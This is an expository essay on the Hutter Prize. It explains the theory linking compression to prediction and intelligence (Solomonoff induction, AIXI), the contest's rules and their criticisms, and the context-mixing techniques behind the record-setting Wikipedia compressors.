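# The Hutter Prize and the claim that compression equals intelligence

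## Hutter's argument from compression to intelligence

The Hutter Prize is a contest that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006, paying people to compress a fixed sample of English Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the previous record. The compression must be lossless, meaning that a program can restore the original file exactly. Hutter's reason for paying, given in the contest's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is that compressing well is "closely related to acting intelligently".

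Hutter's argument links compression to prediction, prediction to action, and action to a formal definition of intelligence. The early steps are theorems, but the later ones hold for an ideal machine that nobody can build, and how far they apply to a real compression program is debatable.

### Why better predictions make shorter files

A compression program has two main parts. The model estimates how probable each possible next symbol is, and the coder turns those estimates into bits. Matt Mahoney, whose program served as the contest's first baseline, explains this division in his textbook *Data Compression Explained* (2010). He writes that coding is a solved problem because Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver proved in 1949 that the best possible code for a symbol of probability $p$ has length $-\log_2 p$ bits, and efficient methods come very close to that. A symbol with probability 1 takes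 no bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their costs add:

$$-\log_2 P(x_1 \dots x_n) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

The left side, the length of the compressed file, equals the right side, the forecaster's logarithmic loss. This standard score is low when the forecaster gave high probability to what then happened.

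As an example, two hypothetical models, each with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, predict the words "roses are red". The flat model gives every word the same chance at every position. The context model bases each word's chance on the words before it.

| Word | Flat model | Bits | Context model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| are | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |
| red | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/8 | 3 |
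| Total | | 30 | | 15 |

The context model halves the file, but on other text it can do worse than the flat model. If the text had been "roses are rod", and the context model had assigned "rod" a probability of about one in a million, that word alone would have taken 20 bits. The total would have been 32 bits, two more than the flat model needs.

Arithmetic coding comes within one bit of the ideal length for a whole message, according to Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. The coder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, so that "roses" gets a stretch 1/1,024 wide. It divides that stretch among the possible second words, giving "are" a quarter of it, and then gives "red" an eighth of that quarter. The last stretch is $2^{-15}$ wide, so a binary fraction of about 15 digits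 is enough to identify a point inside it, and that fraction is the compressed file. To restore the text, the decompressor runs the same model, finds that the fraction falls in the stretch for "roses", writes down that word, and repeats the process for the next one. The compressor and decompressor must compute exactly the same probabilities. Mahoney explains that people cannot do this, which is why they compress text so badly even though they judge likely sentences so well.

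The identity also works in reverse, since a code of length $L$ implies a probability of $2^{-L}$ for the text it encodes. It holds regardless of what the text means. The prize's central claim returned with large language models because their pretraining minimises the same sum.

The decompressor also needs a copy of the model, so Hutter adds the model's own length to the total in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. For data $X$ and model $M$, the total length is $L(M) + \log_2 1/P(X \mid M)$. A model that contains the whole file predicts it perfectly, and a model that treats all files as equally likely is tiny, but neither reduces the total. Useful models lie between these extremes, which is why the contest counts the size of the program together with that of the compressed file.

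### Short programs as predictors

Now let the model be any computer program at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long run of coin flips almost always has a complexity near its length. Changing $U$ changes $K$ by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

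Hutter's example in the Hutter Prize FAQ is a string of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who thinks the digits are random can neither shorten the string nor predict what follows. If each digit has probability one tenth, encoding it takes about 3.32 bits, or about 3,322 bits for the whole string, and no coder can improve on that. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can write a short program that prints all 1,000 digits, and the same program can produce the next one.

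Most data fit many programs at once. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the obvious continuation is 10, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter point to a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits and continues with 58. The usual preference for the simpler rule is Occam's razor. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned it into a formula, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives as

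$$\xi(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}$$

The sum $\xi(x)$ includes every program whose output starts with $x$, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability that a 1 comes next is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. This method of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, favours short programs but rules out a program only when its output contradicts the data.

How good are its predictions? For a sequence that some program can compute, Hutter bounds the total squared error over an endless run:

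$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; -\tfrac12 \ln \xi(x_{1:\infty}) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

The middle term is half the mixture's total code length, measured in natural logarithms. A bound on file size therefore gives a bound on prediction errors, and this step proves that compressing well means predicting well. Suppose the shortest program for the binary digits of π took 1,000 bits. The squared errors would then total at most about 347, and the mixture could assign the correct digit a probability below one half at fewer than 1,400 positions, however long the sequence ran.

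A noisy source needs a more general statement. Let $\mu$ be the true probabilities, unknown to the predictor but computable. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that, for binary sequences,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{x_{<t}}\mu(x_{<t})\bigl(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t})-\mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

The right side is finite, so the mixture's probabilities must converge to the true ones. Convergence alone would still allow infinitely many errors, but Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the number of errors on any computable sequence is finite.

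### From prediction to action

A weather forecaster does not change the weather, but an agent changes what it will see next. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends Solomonoff's mixture to cover this case. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, until the last cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in one line. With $e_t$ for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ taken together, and $1{:}m$ for all cycles from the first to the last, it reads:

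$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Bigl(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's mixture again, except that each program $q$ now stands for a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs consistent with the history so far. The large bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. They average over what the environment might do, with the agent taking the best action at each later step, and work back to the present, much as a chess program does with its opponent's replies.

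What makes such an agent intelligent is a matter of definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Simple environments count for more. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the rest.

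AIXI gets the highest possible score on $\Upsilon$. This is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. They also acknowledge that the choice of universal machine can change how two agents rank, a problem for which they had no elegant solution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Hutter defended the razor in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that one can prove it is the best policy, in a certain sense, if one assumes that the world is simple.

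### What carries over to a real compressor

Nobody can run AIXI as written, because $K$ is not computable. Mahoney's *Rationale* includes the proof. If a program could compute $K$, a few more lines of code could search for the first string with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits and print it. Those lines would be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity would be below 10,000 bits, a contradiction. One can only approach $K$ from above by finding shorter programs, and a contestant who reached the true minimum for the Wikipedia file would never know it. Hutter constructed a bounded version of AIXI, limited to programs of length $l$ and time $t$ per cycle. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, and for 100-bit programs the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

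Joel Veness and colleagues built a more practical descendant by combining a data-compression algorithm with a tree-search planner. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is evidence that a compression method can supply an agent's predictions, although a separate planner used those predictions to choose actions.

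The theorems don't cover small improvements. They describe a predictor that weighs every possible program, and they give no rate at which progress on one finite file turns into better predictions elsewhere, let alone better decisions. As far as the theorems show, someone who beats the record by 1%, the margin the rules require, has only reduced the combined length of program and coded text by 1%. Legg and Hutter raised the same doubt a year after the prize began, when they listed compression among existing tests of machine intelligence. They wrote that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose AI. They added that a young child knows a good deal about how to deal with the world, but that little of this knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

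Hutter's case for real compressors therefore has to rest on plausibility. Its best part is a passage in the FAQ, taken from a Wikipedia article about character codes in web documents, with twelve words blanked out. Matching letter patterns is enough to fill a few of the gaps. Another gap needs the word "two", which the reader gets by counting the kinds of reference listed later in the sentence. Another needs "SGML", the name of an older markup language, which only someone who knows the subject would guess. Each correct guess saves bits, so knowledge of grammar and of the subject shortens the file. This is a good argument that understanding helps compression, but it does not establish that every gain in compression came from understanding.

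The gap between predicting and acting is wider. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest for a very small reward, or climb for no immediate reward and then receive a much larger one on the way down. Two agents keep the same table of past outcomes and so make the same predictions. The agent that looks one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom, and the agent that looks two steps ahead climbs. Their scores differ, although a compressor built from either table would produce the same file. Conversely, in an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, better prediction does not raise an agent's score.

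Hutter's theory also gives stronger guarantees for prediction than for action. When a predictor's choices have no effect on the sequence, he can bound its total loss relative to one that uses the true probabilities. Hutter writes that no comparable bound can hold for agents whose actions change their surroundings, so he relies on weaker guarantees, such as that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the FAQ, he likewise names "compression and utility maximization" as the key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, but the prize measures only compression.

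A further difficulty is that enwik9, the billion-byte Wikipedia extract now in use, is only about 75% clean text by Hutter's estimate. The rest is tables, links, formatting code and similar material. The loss is a plain sum, so saving ten bits on the brackets around a link counts as much as saving ten bits on the date of a treaty. Mahoney notes that the formatting tags compress easily and the user IDs hardly at all, and neither has much to do with knowledge of the world. Hutter replies that people produced this material too, and that compressing the text remains a hard AI problem whatever surrounds it. That is true of the file as a whole, but one can't tell from a new record alone whether the saving came from the articles or from their formatting.

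### From "closely related" to "equivalent"

Hutter words his claim cautiously on the prize page and less cautiously elsewhere. In the FAQ he writes that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures" and, in a list of reasons for preferring exact restoration, that "Lossless compression implies AI". He told Lex Fridman that he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction, but he did not include acting, which his own definition of intelligence requires.

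Mahoney went further, heading one section of the *Rationale* "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". The argument in that section relies on Hutter's theory, but Mahoney also has his own, based on the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes for intelligent if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Suppose a machine could compute the probability $P(s)$ that people would produce any given string of text $s$. For a question $q$, it could then calculate the probability of each answer $a$ as $P(qa)/P(q)$ and choose answers as often as people would, so the judge could not tell the difference. A perfect model of human text is also a perfect compressor of it, so perfect text compression would be enough to pass the test.

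The argument holds for a perfect model, but only in one direction, because passing the imitation game does not require optimal compression. Mahoney (1999) argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that optimal text compression is the harder problem, since a machine can win the game without matching the human distribution, for instance by always giving the most likely answer. A compressor that predicted text this way would need many more bits to encode each less likely phrase. In 2006, Mahoney's answer to whether the benchmark would lead to AI was "That is not known."

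The announcement posted on the technology site Slashdot in August 2006 had less space to explain the argument carefully. In *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*, Baldrson (2006) wrote that Hutter had proved that an optimal AI, after any set of observations, should find the smallest program that predicts them and assume that this program controls the AI's environment. The post linked to Mahoney's essay, which describes the result in nearly the same terms.

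AIXI keeps every program that fits the history and weights each by its length, with each extra bit halving the weight. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 1,000 bits and one of 1,001. The first predicts that a certain action will bring a small reward, and the second predicts that it will bring disaster. An agent that used only the shortest program would take the action. AIXI would probably not, because it gives the second program a third of the total weight.

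The difference also matters for pure prediction. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studied a predictor that uses only the single shortest program. It converges on the right answers when the source is computable and noise-free, but with noise it can fail where Solomonoff's mixture succeeds. Poland and Hutter (2018), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, studied a related method that picks the model giving the shortest total description. They proved that it converges, but with an error bound exponentially larger than the mixture's. Using only the shortest program may do little harm in practice. Hutter does not suggest that it fails on sequences people actually encounter, and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that in the overwhelming majority of cases the shortest program dominates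 the mixture enough to be used for prediction.

The Slashdot summary's larger omission is the reward. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Without the rewards and planning in Hutter's formula, its mixture of programs that explain the past would not determine which action to take.

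## The contest's rules and what they reward

Hutter's contest leaves out reward and planning and awards prize money based only on total size. An entrant supplies a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. When run with no input, the archive must reproduce all $10^9$ bytes of the file exactly. The Hutter Prize rules define the total size as the length of the compressor plus the length of the archive.

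### The file and the money

The contest opened in August 2006 with a smaller file, enwik8, and a fund of 50,000 euros. It paid 500 euros for each percent of improvement, according to Fraser's lecture slides, *The Hutter Prize* (2026). The Hutter Prize page lists two entries dated 16 August that won nothing. Rudi Cilibrasi's program beat the baseline by 0.9%, just short of the required 1%. Dmitry Shkarin's gained 1.5% and ran in half an hour, but its 1,650 MB of memory exceeded the limit.

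Hutter started small so that people could take part with an ordinary home computer and even download the file over an analogue modem. In February 2020 he made the file, the fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space ten times larger. James Bowery, who helps judge the entries, announced the change and, in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (2020), estimated that the new file holds roughly as much text as a person can read in a lifetime.

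For a previous record $L$ and a new total size $S$, the award in euros is

$$500{,}000 \times \left(1-\frac{S}{L}\right)$$

The new size becomes $L$, and the 500,000 in the formula stays the same. The record is 110,793,128 bytes, so the next winner needs a total below 109,685,197 bytes, which would earn the minimum award of about 5,000 euros. Each additional euro requires saving about 222 more bytes. The eight awards in the contest's table of records add up to nearly 38,000 euros. The headline total of 29,945 euros on the same page leaves out the latest award.

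The formula slightly rewards splitting an improvement into several entries. Three improvements of 1%, submitted a month apart, pay about 150 euros more than a single improvement of 3%, but another entrant could win in between. Hutter has relaxed the target once, by 5,000 bytes a day from January 2021, because nobody had beaten the new baseline for almost a year. The first winner on enwik9, in May 2021, would have met the 1% minimum without this change.

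### How the judges check an entry

A program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and it may not use a GPU, the type of chip used to train most neural networks. It may not fetch data from a network or outside files.

The Hutter Prize FAQ gives a time limit of 100 hours on one processor core, but the contest's table of records gives 50. The detailed rules set the exact limit for each program at $70{,}000/T$ hours, where $T$ is the machine's score on the speed test Geekbench 5. The two test machines score about 1,427 and 1,310 on a single core, so their limits are 49 and 53 hours. Bowery (2024) quoted the same formula in *Guidance for new contestants* in February 2024, so the 100-hour figure is out of date.

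Every entry goes through at least 30 days of public comment before Hutter decides whether to pay. Winners must publish documented source code under an open-source licence. Hutter added this requirement for the larger contest because the winner of all four enwik8 awards had kept his code private, which made his ideas useless to others and his records harder to beat. Some contestants worry about theft. *Publishing sources should probably be the last requirement* (Grigorii, 2024) argued that early publication exposes an author to this risk, and Bowery replied that the contest did not require publication before the comment period.

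Checking entries has become harder. In *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, Bowery (2026) reported a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries and offered a trial version of a judging tool. The tool, which leaves the contest's rules unchanged, rebuilds each program, runs it in isolation and measures its resource use.

### Why the program's size counts

The two-part length $L(M) + \log_2 1/P(X \mid M)$ already includes the decompressor, so a 1 GB program that just prints enwik9 gains nothing. The contest also counts the compressor. Otherwise an entrant could prepare a large word table by hand, or with a supercomputer, and put it in the compressor without adding to the total. With both programs counted, Hutter estimates that such a table adds two to three times its size to the total. He wants entrants to write a short program that builds the table from enwik9 instead.

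This limits the size of stored models. Even a model that predicted every character of enwik9 with certainty, reducing the second term to zero, would lose if it took up more than 109.7 MB. At two bytes per parameter, that allows about 55 million parameters, or half as many if the compressor and the decompressor each carry a copy. Language models with billions of parameters are far over the limit.

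Smaller models must also save more space than their weights take up. The current record is 0.89 bits per character. Ten megabytes of stored weights, even counted once, add 0.08 bits per character, so the model must shrink the compressed text by about 9% to offset them. Contestants can respond by keeping the weights small. The 2026 submission *cmix-obias*, for example, uses 23,002 bytes of weights for a neural network trained in advance to correct the main program's predictions.

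In the FAQ, Hutter argues for counting the model at exactly its length in bits by considering the alternatives. If each bit of the model counted half, an entrant would do best to move the whole compressed text into the model. If each bit counted double, the best model would be Solomonoff's universal mixture, which contains nothing specific to the data. Penalties that count parameters instead of bits can fail badly, because a single real number with enough digits could hold all of enwik9. The Bayesian information criterion, a common statistical penalty, would add about 15 bits for that number. These arguments support the two-part formula better than they support the contest's scoring, in which anything in both programs counts more than once. Hutter defends the repeated counting as a practical way to discourage handmade tables and make entrants submit the part that learns.

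### Exact copies and human memory

The contest requires exact restoration of the text, which can look like a poor test of understanding because people remember the gist of an article and forget most of its wording. Hutter replies that any lossy compressor can be made lossless by storing a table of corrections for the decompressor to apply at the end. He adds that enwik9 itself contains few errors and that all contestants face the same ones. Some of these errors carry information. A writer who types "y" for "z" may be using a keyboard from a particular country, and a program that connects such errors with the subject of the article would save bits.

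This is convincing for misspellings but less so for wording. A program that understood a paragraph perfectly would still have to encode whether the writer chose "large" or "big", and across a billion characters such choices may take up a lot of space. These choices would not change the ranking of two programs that handle them equally well, but they affect what the percentages mean. If half of the current record were unavoidable detail of this kind, a 1% reduction in total size would be a 2% reduction in the rest.

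### Tuning to a single file

Machine-learning researchers usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another. The contest has no separate test set, and its rules explicitly allow programs that work on enwik9 and fail on every other input. Fraser argues that systems heavily overfitted to this file must be possible, and he suspects that recent entries are examples. He also says nobody knows whether the winners are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

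Hutter distrusts test sets because text from the internet repeats itself, so test passages may also appear in the training data. A secret file might leak, and a network trained on the whole internet may already have seen any public text. Counting the program's size in the score addresses all these problems, because memorised text makes the program larger. As for entrants tuning their programs to the contest's text, Hutter predicts that the big gains will come from programs that learn rules from the data, and that such programs will also compress other texts well.

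Counting the program's size in the total limits overfitting by luck. An entrant who tries 1,024 versions of a program and keeps the best must write that choice into the program, which takes about ten bits, and chance alone will rarely save much more than that. But counting the size does not prevent specialisation. A rule about the layout of Wikipedia links can save far more space than it takes up and still be useless for compressing a novel. The notes to *fx2-cmix*, the current record holder, list a transformation designed for Wikipedia and a new order for the articles among its main changes. Hutter's prediction may still prove right, but the contest does not test it, because no entry has to run on a second text.

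A competition at the University of Aveiro in Portugal did include such a test. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes 117 valid compressors that ran on eight public files and eight hidden ones. The files included protein sequences, source code, astronomical images and two different excerpts from Wikipedia. The organisers capped the decompressor at 1 MB instead of adding its size to the score.

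One public file held the output of a pseudo-random number generator. Ordinary compressors could not shrink it, but one team recognised the generator and had its program try 65,536 possible starting values (seeds). The program found the right one and stored the entire file in 14 bytes. The same method failed on the hidden file, which came from a different seed. The team had really discovered a short program for the public file, much like recognising the digits of π, and the result helped its entry rank highly overall. But Ribeiro and colleagues judged the program's general performance more modest, and the hidden file gave them direct evidence of this. A permanent prize would need a new supply of secret files, and Hutter's worry about leaks would apply to each of them.

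### The ban on GPUs

Hutter gives two main reasons for the hardware limits. The first is cost. One of the most successful early contestants had no computer with enough memory for a full test. The nearest one he could find was 7 or 8 km away by bicycle and had only 512 MB, so he usually worked on a 5 MB sample. Bowery describes the contest as open to people who are "skill-rich but cash-poor". The second is that GPUs favour methods that do the same calculation on many numbers at once, so a good idea that doesn't fit this pattern would look worse than it is.

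A penalty for slow programs could in theory replace the fixed time limit. The theoretically natural penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, but this would add only 21 bits more to the score of a program that took 30 days than to that of one that took a second. That difference is about three bytes, which is negligible in a total of 110 million.

The limits make the contest fairer, so that the prize doesn't simply go to whoever can spend the most. Hutter also claims that algorithmic progress is arguably as measurable in 100 hours as in 10,000. That is harder to accept for neural networks, because some methods outperform others only when given a lot of computation, and a contest with a low limit will rank them too low.

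### Large models and sequential learning

Hutter's answer to the ceiling on stored models is sequential learning, in which a network trains on the file while coding it. The compressor starts with an untrained network whose initial weights come from a short recipe. It predicts the first symbol, encodes it, adjusts the weights in the light of that symbol, and goes on to the next. The decompressor starts with the same network. After decoding the first symbol it makes the same adjustment, so it arrives at the same prediction for the second. Both programs end up with a fully trained network that neither of them had to store. If $A$ is the learning program and $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after symbol $t$, the cost of restoring the file is about

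$$L(A) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t), \qquad \theta_t = A(\theta_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The first term covers only the code. Memorising does not help by itself, because the program must encode each symbol before learning from it. But the early predictions are poor, which makes the compressed file larger, and the decompressor has to repeat all the training.

*tufazip* (He, 2026) applies this method, outside the prize, to a network of 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, the final weights would take 326 MB, about three times the prize record. The program stores only a 4.33 MB starting model, trained in advance, and learns the rest from the file. But Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that it needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file. Both the GPUs and the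 running time would disqualify it from the prize.

Sequential learning also does not help a contestant use knowledge that a network acquired elsewhere. Hutter refuses to give contestants even a shared database of background facts, because he argues that Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a good program to extract its own. If programs could not do this, he writes, it would show that enwik9 is not a representative sample and that the contest should use larger sources.

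The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that the contest has already become irrelevant in practice. He admires the size charge as a defence against cheating, but points out that AI now improves through huge models, huge collections of text and specialised chips, all of which the rules exclude. He illustrates this with a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. That is 0.00125 bytes saved per byte, so the model pays for its extra size only after

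$$\frac{10^{12}}{0.00125} = 8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 800 TB of text. The conclusion does not depend on the small saving he assumes. Even a model that removed all of the record's 0.89 bits per character would need about 9 TB of similar text to pay for itself, and enwik9 is 9,000 times smaller than that.

The calculation applies to models trained in advance. If a network learned sequentially from many terabytes of text, its weights would add nothing to the compressed length, and Hutter suggests larger collections of text as one solution. Branwen's criticism is therefore much stronger against the 1 GB file and the 50-hour limit than against the two-part length, whose logic he accepts.

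His replacement drops the penalty for size. Entrants would train on any public text and submit a frozen model, which the organisers would run within a fixed budget of computation. The score would depend on how well the model predicted edits that people made to Wikipedia after the submission date, which it could not have memorised. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions. If the champion gave the next word a probability of 1/8 and the entrant gave it 1/4, the entrant would gain one bit, while a model that copied the champion would gain nothing.

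This would let large models compete and would test them on new text, which the present contest does not do. It would also bring back the inequality Hutter wanted to avoid, because the budget covers running a model but doesn't limit the cost of training it. Branwen expects the shared predictions to reduce the advantage of size, since a bigger model would get no credit for predictions the champion already makes. It could still gain a lot by making better ones. Scores from different months would also be hard to compare, because some months' edits are easier to predict than others. In the present contest, anyone with a suitable PC can run a 2019 program and a 2024 program on enwik9 and compare the results byte for byte.

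## How the winning programs work and what the records show

All eight winning programs use context mixing, in which many small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1, and another part of the program blends their estimates. The method comes from PAQ, a family of free compressors that Mahoney began in 2002. His version paq8f was the contest's first baseline, and the later winners built on PAQ's code or ideas.

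### How context mixing works

A PAQ-style program handles the file one bit at a time, with eight bits to a character. Each of its models keeps statistics on a different kind of context. One might use the last two characters, another the last five, and another the current and previous words. When the text has reached "roses ar", the five-character model looks up what came after "es ar" earlier in the file. If an "e" nearly always followed, the model gives a high probability to each bit of "e" in turn.

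The estimates often conflict, and a plain average would waste information. If one model is 99.9% sure of a 1 and another has no evidence either way and gives 50%, the average is about 75%, which loses most of what the first model had learned. The method that Mahoney calls logistic mixing converts each estimate $p_i$ to a different scale before adding:

$$x_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i x_i}}$$

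On this scale 50% becomes 0, so it has no effect on the sum, and 99.9% becomes 6.9. The weight $w_i$ reflects how useful model $i$ has been so far. Once the program has coded the actual bit $y$, which is 0 or 1, it corrects every weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-p)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The table shows one step for three hypothetical models, with $\eta = 0.02$.

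| Model | Estimate $p_i$ | $x_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | New weight after a 1 | New weight after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.806 | 0.762 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.401 | 0.393 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The weighted sum is 1.92, which gives a probability of 0.87 that the bit is a 1. Encoding the bit takes about 0.20 bits in the compressed file if it is a 1 and 2.97 if it is a 0. Model A's weight changes most in either case because its estimate was furthest from 0.5.

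After each bit, the mixer adjusts its weights in the direction that would have let that bit be encoded in less space. This makes the mixer a very small neural network, trained to minimize the length of the compressed text. An arithmetic coder uses the mixer's predictions to encode the bits. Because the mixer learns only from bits it has already processed, the decompressor can recompute the weights as it runs, and the file doesn't need to contain them.

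Real programs keep many sets of weights and switch between them by context, so one model can get more weight inside a table and another in ordinary prose. The current record holder, fx2-cmix, has 461 models, according to its log. It descends from Byron Knoll's cmix, which also includes an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from one character to the next.

### The awards on two files

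The sizes, dates and awards below come from the Hutter Prize page. The bits per character follow from the total sizes.

| File | Date | Author | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Award (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | Mar 2006 | Matt Mahoney | paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.466 | baseline |
| enwik8 | Sep 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.366 | 3,416 |
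| enwik8 | May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.319 | 1,732 |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.276 | 1,614 |
| enwik8 | Nov 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.223 | 2,085 |
| enwik9 | Jul 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 1.8 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | baseline |
| enwik9 | May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | 9,000 |
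| enwik9 | Jul 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | 5,187 |
| enwik9 | Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | 6,911 |
| enwik9 | Sep 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | 7,950 |

Margaritov's 1.13% improvement in 2021 was worth about 5,660 euros under the payout formula. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner* explains that a bonus for the long wait since the previous benchmark raised the award by 60%.

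On enwik8 the total fell by 16.6% in eleven and a half years, with about three fifths of the saving in the first fourteen months. On enwik9 it fell by 5.0% in just over five years, with more than half of the saving in 2024. The drop from 1.223 to 0.933 bits per character between the two halves of the table comes mostly from the switch to enwik9. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists results for phda9 1.8 on both files, which work out to 1.20 bits per character on enwik8 and 0.93 on enwik9. A program that learns as it goes does better on a longer file because it has more text to learn from, and the later articles may also be easier to predict.

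### What the winners added

Rhatushnyak's first winning program contained a list of common English words and replaced each with a short code. Mostly because of this list, the program was about 139,000 bytes larger than Mahoney's baseline, but the compressed text was 1.39 million bytes smaller. Short codes also let a model use more of the preceding text at once.

Starlit, whose name stands for "SorTing ARticLes by sImilariTy", changed the order of the articles. Context-mixing programs adapt to what they have just coded, so an article on one chemical element takes fewer bits to encode right after an article on another element than after a biography.

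For fx2-cmix, Orav and Knoll worked out a new order for the articles using a commercial language model that turns each article into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. According to the notes to *fx2-cmix*, they reduced each list to a single number, sorted the articles by it, grouped neighbours into clusters, and then moved some kinds of page, such as disambiguation pages, to the end by hand.

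The file sizes in the notes make it possible to work out what the ordering cost:

| Part of the total | Bytes | Times counted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed text | 110,111,245 | 1 |
| Program code | 140,332 | 2 |
| Word list (44,515 words) | 100,088 | 2 |
| Article order | 201,043 | 1 |

The article order counts only once toward the entry's size because the decompressor doesn't need it. Wikipedia's articles have ID numbers, so a program can presumably sort them back into their original sequence. The large model used to identify similar articles doesn't count toward the size. Reordering is the best evidence in the contest that meaning helps compression, since articles on related subjects share words and phrases. But that separate model found the relationships, and the winning program, fx2-cmix, only uses the resulting list of about 200 kB.

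The 2023 award was mainly for speed. In June 2021 Knoll had a program, cmix-hp, whose archive was more than a million bytes smaller than starlit's. Hutter (2021), in *Re: HKCP Time*, told him that cmix-hp was "by any measure" too slow, although he accepted starlit, which ran for 67 hours against a limit of 60. Two years later Kumar won with fast-cmix, whose archive was 33,420 bytes larger than cmix-hp's. Knoll's program had therefore already achieved most of the record's 1% improvement in 2021.

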